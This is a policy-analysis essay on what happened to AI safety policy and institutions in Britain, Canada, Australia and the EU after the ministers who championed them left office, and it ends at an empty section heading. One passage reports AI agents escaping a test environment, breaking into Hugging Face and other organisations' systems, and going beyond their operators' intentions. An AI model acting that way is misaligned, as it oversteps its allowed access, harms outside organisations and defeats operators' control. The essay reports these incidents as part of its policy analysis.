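Some officials left without losing an election. Chloe Smith, who was technology secretary when Hogarth took the job, and Paul Scully, a junior minister, did not stand for Parliament again. Scully reported to the Commons on Bletchley on 9 November 2023 (Scully 2023), and Sunak dropped him from the government in a reshuffle four days later.

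According to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, de Zoete led the work on Bletchley and on setting up the institute, and was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the following summit, in Seoul. Like most political advisers, he lost his job along with the prime minister. He then joined a research group on AI governance at Oxford, and AISI now lists him as its director. The government was without his experience for a while, but the Oxford group employed him until the institute could use him again.

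Clifford advised both prime ministers, but on different priorities. He worked with Sunak on a summit on the risks of AI and with Starmer on a plan to use AI for economic growth.

### The law Labour promised

Labour went into the election with a more demanding policy than Sunak's. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* describes the broader aim as putting the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Labour's June manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

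Kyle became technology secretary in July. On the 17th the King read out the government's programme for the parliamentary session, which contained more than 35 bills, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). None was an AI bill, although Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected one. The King said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models.

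GZERO Media reported that the government had pulled the bill at the last minute without giving a reason. One technology executive suspected that ministers did not want to undermine their message about growth. Reiners's explanation was that departments can bring only so many bills in a session and AI was a lower priority. Both explanations could be true. The speech did include bills on cyber security and digital information.

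The government kept putting the bill off. TIME noted in January 2025 that the promised rules had yet to reach Parliament, and Kraus found the same in August. Kyle still had not introduced the bill when Starmer moved him to another department in September 2025.

The departure of its champion does not explain what stopped the bill, because Kyle had made the promise himself and then spent fourteen months in the job best suited to keeping it. Donald Trump's election is not a full explanation either. Kraus thinks Trump's administration did much to turn other democracies away from AI safety, which may well have affected the bill in 2025, but Labour had left it out four months before Trump won.

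Sunak was in no hurry to regulate, and it is hard to say whether he would have done better than Labour. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that his government was drafting a law, which people expected to make the companies' voluntary commitments compulsory. If the rumours were right, the two parties were closer than their public positions suggested. But the law might never have passed, as Labour's own experience shows.

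### The turn to growth

Starmer's ministers had inherited tight budgets and needed good news. Dunn describes a November 2024 cabinet meeting where the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced Hassabis. In 2023 Hassabis had briefed Sunak on whether AI posed an existential threat. This time he talked about economic growth and a faster, more productive state. Starmer told his ministers to be optimistic, and Case remembered "real enthusiasm" in the room.

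Starmer had also been talking privately to Clifford and to Tony Blair, whose institute had estimated that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. Dunn is openly hostile to the government's embrace of AI, and much of the article relies on anonymous interviews, but Case gave his account of the meeting on the record.

The episode complicates Leicht's explanation of Sunak's interest, because Starmer had access to some of the same experts. Starmer needed different things from them, and they may have wanted to tell him different things. With little money to spend, he had an obvious reason to prefer discussing savings.

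In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford had written. It proposed special zones for data centres, wider use of public data to train models, and much faster adoption of AI in public services. Kyle spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector, and the spending review that June allocated £2 billion to the plan.

TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeats a claim that the government's growth document never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". That may be true of the launch material, but the action plan itself discusses safety and recommends that the government keep supporting the institute and help it grow. So the government had greatly changed its emphasis but had not decided that the institute was a mistake.

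### A new name and a narrower remit

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. The government complained that the Paris text did not properly address national security, so the refusal is ambiguous evidence that Britain had lost interest in safety, although people often cite it together with the renaming as proof.

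The change of remit is easier to judge, because the founding paper had set out what the institute would test.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack | A testing priority | The main focus |
| Loss of control | A testing priority | Absent from the announcement, but Kyle raised it ten days later |
| Weak safeguards and insecure models | A testing priority | No announced change |
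| Bias and other effects on society | A testing priority | No more work on bias or freedom of speech |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a separate priority | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure. eWeek is right about the written remit, since the founding document includes tests for bias and discrimination. But Kyle and Hogarth may have been right about the institute's work in practice. TIME's description of that work, published a month before the renaming, listed weapons, cyberattack, autonomous action, manipulation and the ease of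 removing a model's safeguards, but not bias.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the safety institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory. It described the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI, which carry their own risks. This is a reasonable worry about the safety institute's future, but the work Kyle announced was testing for dangerous abilities, much as before.

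The new remit announced in February 2025 was a loss for people concerned about biased algorithms, but it was arguably closer to the concerns of people worried about mass casualties than the old one. However, the announcement left out loss of control, which matters a lot to the second group. Kyle (2025) addressed this omission in a written statement to Parliament on 24 February. He cited Bengio's report as a warning that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said that Britain could not afford to ignore this.

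That sentence is probably the best evidence in the British case that Labour inherited Sunak's approach to AI risk. Sunak had proposed the expert report and his government had commissioned it. Fifteen months later, a Labour minister used it to explain loss of control to Parliament.

### How much Labour inherited

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) survived the change of government. It continued to test models before release, including OpenAI's o1, which came out after the election. In November 2024 its leaders were working on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* counts ten equivalent bodies in an international network.

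Kyle also named the risk of mass harm. Starmer said that AI "must be within a regulated framework", which is far too general to count as a warning about that risk.

Neither of them had advanced a measure against catastrophic risk by September 2025. Kyle's criminal misuse team was new, but it dealt mainly with crimes such as fraud and child abuse images. He also told the institute to test models wherever they came from, open or closed, though the founding paper had already included open-source systems.

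One could read the institute's survival as proof that Labour had taken up the issue. With its huge majority, Labour could easily have closed a project its rival had championed, but it kept the institute and gave it new work. By Stephenson's reasoning, Labour cannot have thought the institute was doing the party much harm.

The institute's survival is weak evidence of Labour's commitment, because keeping it required no argument with anyone powerful. It regulated nobody, the companies cooperated with it, and it gave Britain some standing abroad. A binding law would have meant a dispute with the companies, and TIME pointed out that the government had good reason not to antagonise firms that could expand or shrink their British operations. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

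Labour kept most of what Sunak built, but it has not passed the AI law its own manifesto promised. The missing law does not prove that Labour failed to take up the issue from Sunak, because he left no AI law either.

The lack of a law still matters for the institute, because voluntary access limits what it can do. It often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A law could have given it a right to information that did not depend on the companies' goodwill.

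Labour seems to have inherited the institute and much of the concern behind it, but not the priority Sunak gave it. Kyle did rather more than fund the institute and leave it alone, which was all it needed from a minister. The summit and the access agreements had depended on a prime minister giving the subject his own time, and Starmer focused on growth instead.

Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit and no bill followed, although Reiners had expected Starmer to legislate and to concentrate on short-term harms such as bias. Reiners's colleague Scott Bade was more accurate, predicting that Britain would keep taking part in international discussions with its ambitions "dialed down a peg or two".

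### Sunak after office

Sunak became an ordinary MP again. Dunn reported in April 2026 that Sunak had taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. Clifford also joined Anthropic. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* treats his move as an embarrassment for a government that wanted Britain to have its own AI capabilities.

Sunak has stayed involved in a more awkward way than Sam Nunn, who did so through a nonprofit. Sunak now advises two companies, one of which, Anthropic, was among the three he had pressed for access to their models. The institute he founded has tested Anthropic's work. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his policy, and an adviser inside a company might persuade it to cooperate with government testers. But ministers have reason to discount what he says about AI regulation, because it would affect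 both companies he advises.

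## Ministers moved by their own party in Britain, Canada and Australia

Sunak's defeat changed both the ministers and the governing party. Labour has since changed its own ministers twice without an election, and Canada's Liberals and Australia's Labor Party also replaced the ministers responsible for AI while staying in power. Because the governing party stayed the same, these changes are better evidence of the effect of one person's departure than Sunak's defeat is.

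### Were Champagne and Husic champions?

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, introduced the AI and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The proposed act covered "high-impact" systems and defined harm as injury, damaged property or economic loss suffered by an individual, with separate provisions on biased decisions. In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose models. He also negotiated a voluntary code for companies developing generative AI, and in November 2024 he launched a Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years.

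In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's minister for industry and science, published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails included testing, record-keeping and human oversight. They would also have applied to general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody can foresee all the uses of such models.

Champagne and Husic represented Canada and Australia at Bletchley, where both countries agreed to a declaration warning of catastrophic harm. On a generous reading, that counts as naming the risk. But the laws they proposed were mainly about discrimination, unsafe products and public trust, and mass casualties were at most a secondary concern. Both men are therefore partial champions at most, closer to Hawley than to Sunak. Champagne has the stronger claim because he founded an institute to study the safety of advanced AI, while Husic left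 only a proposal.

### From Kyle to Kendall

Starmer moved Peter Kyle to the business department in September 2025 and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. Kanishka Narayan, who had entered Parliament in 2024, became her junior minister for AI and online safety.

Kyle had warned Parliament about danger from the models themselves, but Kendall's main theme was sovereignty, meaning Britain's ability to build and control its own AI. In a 2026 speech, summarised in DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she cited UK AISI as an example of a government prepared to move quickly. *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026) describes her record as a state fund for British AI companies, a £1.1 billion plan for AI chips and a ban on social media for under-16s.

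Her colleagues in the House of Lords still talked about control. On 8 January 2026 the government's spokesperson told peers that the government was acting to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", and gave the previous government some credit (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Three weeks later the Lords debated superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The spokesperson closed the debate by saying that Britain should take the risks seriously but that leading in AI development "will keep us safest of all", which was close to the opposite of what the worried peers were asking for (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

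The promised bill still did not appear. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), by a Labour author, complained about the delay and blamed "competing priorities". In May 2026 an MP asked how the government was making sure that AI was developed responsibly. Narayan named UK AISI, a growing industry of firms that check AI products, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). Such regulation falls on the organisation that deploys a model, such as a hospital or bank. Labour's manifesto had promised rules for the companies that build the models, so this was a different policy, though ministers did not announce it as a change.

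Kyle had not introduced a bill either, so it would be unfair to blame Kendall for its absence. The harm from Kyle's move seems to have been smaller. The technology department lost a minister who was willing to explain loss of control in public, and for about a year nobody else of his rank did so.

### Three directors in a year

UK AISI's leadership was changing at the same time. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, became the technology department's interim director general for AI in August 2025. His official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both the institute and "AI opportunities" among his responsibilities, so one official oversaw both the growth plan and the body that tests for danger. That same month Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became Starmer's AI adviser and could no longer work at the institute full-time.

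Ilott's replacement was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute confirmed this only after a journalist asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, took the appointment as a step towards defence and away from safety. Beaumont's background makes that reading understandable, but someone from GCHQ is also clearly useful to an institute that tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons. Beaumont said he wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security".

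He stayed less than a year. In March 2026 the government rehired Henry de Zoete, the adviser who had led Sunak's work on Bletchley. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that the job was part-time and mostly about attracting investment, although de Zoete would also represent Britain abroad and help with AI policy. A Labour MP who had recently been a minister publicly welcomed de Zoete despite his long history with the Conservatives and the Vote Leave campaign.

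In August 2026 de Zoete became director of UK AISI and Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. According to his government profile, *Nate Burnikell*, he had been head of safety in the taskforce that preceded the institute, and later ran the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. Almost three years after Bletchley, and under the third prime minister since the institute opened, the politicians who created it had all gone, but two people who had helped them build it were running it.

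### Burnham abolishes the department

Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026, and Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister on 20 July. He removed Kendall and sacked Kyle, who was by then business secretary. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, also left for personal reasons, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026).

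Burnham also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023. Most of its work went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds. The culture department took over online harms and digital transformation, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work and is close to the prime minister. Narayan got a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, and permission to attend cabinet.

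The business magazine Raconteur calls this the most senior position AI has ever had in a British government. That is true of the job title, but Kendall and Kyle were full cabinet members whose responsibilities included AI. Burnham replaced a secretary of state with a broader brief with a more junior minister who works almost entirely on AI. Whether this gives AI policy more weight in government depends on how much Burnham listens to the new minister.

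Two people who had worked for both Sunak and Starmer objected to the reorganisation. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford called it "a big mistake" that would waste time. Raconteur also cites the Institute for Government's estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up, and considerably more in lost productivity. The upheaval could take six months, according to industry estimates.

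Downing Street answered that the merger would make technology part of the government's work on economic growth, and Reynolds said it brought technology closer to industrial policy. Neither point has much to do with catastrophic risk or explains why Burnham kept UK AISI out of the growth ministry. The Cabinet Office may well be the better place for the institute itself, which answers to every department there and no longer has to compete for attention with chip funding and research grants. Hogarth's worry about staff applies wherever the institute sits, because it depends on specialists whom AI companies would like to hire, and a few resignations would do more damage there than in most parts of the civil service.

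At the time, Burnham had said little about AI. Welcoming his promotion, Narayan said the risks "are real", but the worries he mentioned were about jobs and the pace of change, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

### A minister who changed his tune

Narayan is a useful comparison because he kept the AI brief while almost everything around him changed. In February 2026 he told company founders that Britain needed to own more technology before it could expect to influence it. He compared the country to a passenger who has to reach "the front of the bus" before taking the wheel (Narayan, 2026, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*). The dangers he listed were a chatbot that degraded people, the speed at which new models overtook start-ups, and lost jobs.

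In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. On 7 September Narayan made a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), about such incidents, including one that UK AISI had reported about its own work. He said the agents had chosen for themselves how to carry out a task and had gone beyond what their operators intended. He also said the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

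By 12 October he was warning of "the age of superintelligence" and calling for "machines that leave us human beings in charge", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Eight months earlier he had spoken mainly about ownership. The incidents are the obvious explanation for the change, though his promotion may have freed him to say more.

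According to the same speech, the White House had barred Britain from the latest American models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and lifted the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. Sunak had originally obtained access by asking three chief executives for it. A British law might have bound the companies to some extent, but it could not have stopped an American president from overruling them, so in this case a minister willing to spend time on the problem helped UK AISI more than a law would have.

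### No bill for the sake of a bill

Narayan was much less keen to regulate developers. At Labour's conference that autumn he claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that he thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but it can avoid this by buying licences. Copyright law also doesn't prevent a dangerous model trained in California from being used in Britain.

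Four days after Breese's article, Narayan said in a speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary". The accompanying plans were modest. The government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, and look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a hospital, and not to the company whose model caused it.

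Backbenchers went further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by its effects, covering a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities in charge. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such a system. Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene.

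Sobel's bill was a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces without government backing, and few of those become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of its second reading and predicted that it would probably not get much further. Sobel nonetheless meets the definition of a champion because he named the risk and sponsored a measure against it. He took up the same subject as Sunak and Kyle but inherited nothing else from them, and he emerged during a crisis, much as Petridou and colleagues would expect.

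### Burnham takes it up himself

Burnham told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His real change of emphasis came two months later. In the last week of November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November, and on 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point".

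Burnham based this largely on a letter from UK AISI published that day, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He read out its conclusion that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. The directors also wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

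The announcements that followed are in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.
- Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.
- UK AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the preceding G20 meeting in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries.
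- The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The only bill on the list is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. By early December 2026, almost two and a half years after Labour's manifesto, the government had announced no plan for a law on frontier developers.

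Burnham had been in office for nineteen weeks when he spoke. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had been "largely peripheral" for him in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd credited the attack and the letter with prompting Burnham's interest, and thought it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". Burnham more or less agreed about the timing, telling the MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office. He seems to have been responding to events rather than continuing work that Starmer or Kyle had left him.

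Events alone would have given Burnham little to say about loss of control, since an attack on a benefits department is an argument for better cyber defences. He also talked about AI that improves itself because an institute Sunak had founded as Conservative prime minister had briefed him on it, and because one of the letter's two signatories had been Sunak's AI adviser. Sunak's indirect influence on Burnham was considerable.

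Burnham's programme is also closer to Sunak's than to Labour's manifesto, combining an international meeting, a state testing institute and voluntary cooperation from the companies. Its most ambitious part needs American agreement, and the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his speech with Trump's view that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs.

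### Canada's bill died before its sponsor moved

Canada's AI and Data Act lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament was suspended, ending every bill that had not yet passed. A Commons committee had been working on Bill C-27, which contained the Act, for more than a year, and businesses and civil society groups had criticised the AI part as vague. Champagne was still industry minister at the time and moved to finance in March, when Mark Carney replaced Trudeau, so his departure cannot have caused the bill to lapse.

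The turnover may have affected whether anyone revived Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. In May 2025 Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, as Canada's first AI minister. The following month Solomon listed his priorities as building up Canadian AI companies, spreading the use of AI, earning public trust and keeping control of Canadian data and computing power. He thought Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation, and he did not intend to bring back the act as a whole. Catastrophic risk was not one of his priorities, although the Canadian AI Safety Institute stayed open.

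Champagne remained one of the most powerful people in the government and could have argued for the bill, but a minister who stays in cabinet does not necessarily keep pursuing the same policy. His first budget, that November, put more than C$900 million into public computing infrastructure for AI.

### Australia swaps guardrails for an institute

Of the cases here, Husic's removal comes closest to a clear test of whether a minister lost his post over AI policy. Labor won a second term in May 2025 and dropped him from the ministry days later. The party's factions share out ministerial posts, and his faction in New South Wales had to give one up. No one has shown that AI policy played a part.

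His successor, Tim Ayres, did not adopt the guardrails. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, recommended pausing them until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. Husic argued from the backbenches for a dedicated AI act. The National AI Plan that Ayres published in December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators instead.

A week before the plan, however, Ayres announced A$29.9 million for an Australian AI Safety Institute, which Husic had never managed to set up. Kate Conroy became its first general manager in May 2026, according to ABC News (2026), when the industry department still described her team as "working to establish" it. The institute, which is part of the department, will monitor and test AI and share its findings, but has no power to regulate.

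Ayres dropped the guardrails that Husic, a minister from his own party, had proposed, and then created the kind of body that champions elsewhere had built. Husic might have kept the proposal going for longer if he had stayed, but he had not produced a bill in the eight months after publishing it.

### The four handovers compared

| Handover | Did the body or law survive? | Did the successor name the risk? | Did the successor advance a measure? |
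|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle to Kendall, September 2025 | UK AISI survived; there was no law | Not prominently | No |
| Kendall to Narayan, under Burnham, July 2026 | UK AISI survived; its department did not | Yes, Narayan by October and Burnham in November | Yes, a cabinet committee and new money, after the November cyberattack |
| Champagne to Solomon, 2025 | The institute survived; the bill had already lapsed | Not among his first priorities | No new law in 2025 |
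| Husic to Ayres, May 2025 | The guardrails did not survive | Only in general terms | Yes, a safety institute |

Institutes fared well whoever was minister, but binding rules did not. No government in the table passed a law on frontier models under either the original minister or the successor, so the loss of a champion is a weak explanation for the missing laws. Ministers in all three governments seem to have chosen, as Labour did in its first year, to avoid conflict with the AI companies.

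These cases also count against the expectation that a change of party does more damage than a change of person. Ayres dropped a policy from his own party, while Labour kept an institute that the Conservatives had founded. The comparison is not quite fair, because the policy was harder to keep than the institute. Kendall, Solomon and Ayres also took over within five months of one another, soon after Trump's return to the White House, and all three worked for governments that wanted growth. Their similar priorities are not surprising given these shared pressures.

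## Dragoș Tudorache's exit and the European institutions after 2024

Dragoș Tudorache left the European Parliament in July 2024 because he had chosen not to run again. By then the EU's rules for the most capable AI models were law, while Britain, Canada and Australia had not passed comparable legislation. If a statute protects a policy after the officials who wrote it leave, the effect should be visible in the EU.

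### Why Tudorache left

Tudorache had been a judge, a Commission official and Romania's interior minister, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. He entered the European Parliament in 2019, determined to work on AI regulation if he got the chance, Romania Insider reports. He chaired a special committee on AI and then became one of the AI Act's two rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position on a bill and negotiate it with national governments. He represented the civil liberties committee, according to his OECD profile, *Dragoș Tudorache*. His co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, represented the internal market committee.

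In an interview before the June 2024 election, Tudorache said he was leaving for personal and professional reasons and declined to give details. The interview appeared in Science|Business' *Right now, it’s ‘mission impossible’ for European firms to create leading generative AI*. There is no sign that AI policy influenced his decision. The AI Act was finished, and his small party, REPER, won no seats that June, so he might well have lost his seat anyway.

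His later remarks make him look less like a champion of catastrophic-risk policy than his admiration for *Superintelligence* does. In May 2026 he explained the Act to a group of Romanian teenagers, in a conversation published by Burcă in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*. He began with recruitment software that discriminated against women and minorities, then discussed bank loans and insurance, and said that AI "remains a tool in your hands". Someone worried about loss of control would be unlikely to describe it that way. His wish to reassure sixteen-year-olds may partly explain these remarks, but he had also lobbied from the start for a fairly light-touch law. The best reason to count him as a champion is still the chapter on systemic risk that he helped to negotiate.

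### The safety job he did not get

Tudorache had pushed hard for a central European body to oversee AI, and the Commission set one up in 2024 as the AI Office. On 13 June that year Table.Media (2024), relaying the French outlet Contexte, reported that he would head the office's AI safety unit, A.3. In that job he would have run the team applying rules he had helped write. The unit evaluates and tests general-purpose models, especially those with systemic risk.

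Four days later, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed the post as vacant and said an announcement would probably come in the summer. In late November, Tudorache instead joined the private office of Stéphane Séjourné, the new commissioner for industrial strategy, according to *EU industry chief Séjourné fleshes out cabinet positions* (Comte, Hirst and Bertuzzi, 2024). It is unclear why the safety appointment fell through.

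The Commission could move quickly when it promoted its own officials. On 23 May 2024, *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* (Kroet, 2024) predicted a long wait for the AI Office's director. Six days later the Commission chose Lucilla Sioli, who had worked there since 1997, according to Euronews. But the office's safety unit had no permanent head for eighteen months, until December 2025, when *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the post had gone to another long-serving official.

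Sioli ran the unit herself in the meantime. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of reporting by Politico, describes Delescluse as a specialist in telecoms policy and roaming charges with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. The office took even longer to find a lead scientific adviser. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment about two years after the office opened, as enforcement of the Act was beginning.

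Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) attributes the office's recruitment problems to low pay, slow procedures and nationality rules. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, recruits had to be EU citizens, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The safety unit hired capable specialists, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, but at least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. UK AISI could recruit people of almost any nationality and had around 250 staff that August, 90 of them technical.

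Tudorache, a former minister who had negotiated the Act, would have had more standing than an acting head to demand staff and money, but he could not have changed the EU's pay scales and was not a scientist. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel complained in 2024 that both senior posts had been empty for more than 100 days. They wanted the Commission to look outside its own ranks for a scientific adviser, arguing that a respected scientist would attract others. By that reasoning, the office needed such a scientist more than it needed a well-known politician.

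The vacancy did not stop the unit's main project, a code of practice on how developers can comply with the model rules. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, Euronews reported, and published the code in July, a few weeks before the rules began to apply. Yoshua Bengio, who had led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, chaired one of the groups of outside experts that drafted the code. Twenty-seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed it by mid-September, but Meta refused.

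### New commissioners, same president

Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the two commissioners who had presented the AI Act in 2021, also left in 2024. Breton, the internal market commissioner, resigned on 16 September and accused Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, of asking France to replace him. France nominated Stéphane Séjourné in his place. Vestager's term ended with the old Commission at the end of November.

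Unlike Sunak, neither had made catastrophic risk a personal cause. Vestager told the BBC in June 2023 that discrimination was a more pressing danger than extinction, which she thought unlikely. Their departures removed two people with a stake in the Act as a whole.

Most of the AI file went to Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative whose portfolio is "Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy", according to Table.Media's *Transition teams* (2024). The European Commission lists Tudorache as a diplomatic adviser in Séjourné's office, responsible for trade talks, raw materials and relations with the United States and China. He also follows Virkkunen's work, including "cloud and AI". A colleague is responsible for simplifying EU law.

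Von der Leyen stayed in office, and she may have mattered more than any of the others. In September 2023 she read the one-sentence extinction statement aloud in her annual State of the Union address. She therefore has some claim to be counted among the champions, although the Commission's original draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models until Parliament and the national governments added them. In 2025 she withdrew a proposed law on AI liability and began easing the burden of EU regulation on business. The subject did not stay at the top of her agenda even though she remained president. Similarly, Champagne remained in the Canadian cabinet, but his bill was not revived.

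### Who watches the Act in Parliament

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees set up a joint group after the 2024 election to monitor how the Commission carried out the Act. Its chairs are Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish member who won his seat that June. McNamara is Tudorache's closest equivalent to a successor, since he belongs to the same political group, Renew, and took over the AI file on the same committee.

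McNamara's comments to Transformer were about capacity. He said the salaries on offer would be good in almost any other field, but "they don't compete" with what AI companies pay. It is useful for an overseer to worry about this, but raising it is not the same as naming the risk.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff. By October 2026 he was complaining that the Commission enforced the Act too weakly and that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, described these complaints to Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) and said that Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, had also pointed to gaps in the law that recent incidents had exposed.

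Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak had also spent years on the Act in the previous Parliament, and they stayed on as members who could explain it after Tudorache left. Benifei, who counted as a champion only under the looser definition, has been better placed to continue Tudorache's work than Donelan was to continue Sunak's, because Donelan lost her seat.

Interest has also spread beyond the people who wrote the Act. In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP from a right-wing group, asked whether the Commission had the technical capacity to supervise advanced models, after Anthropic's Mythos showed unusual hacking abilities. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit.

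### What the omnibus changed

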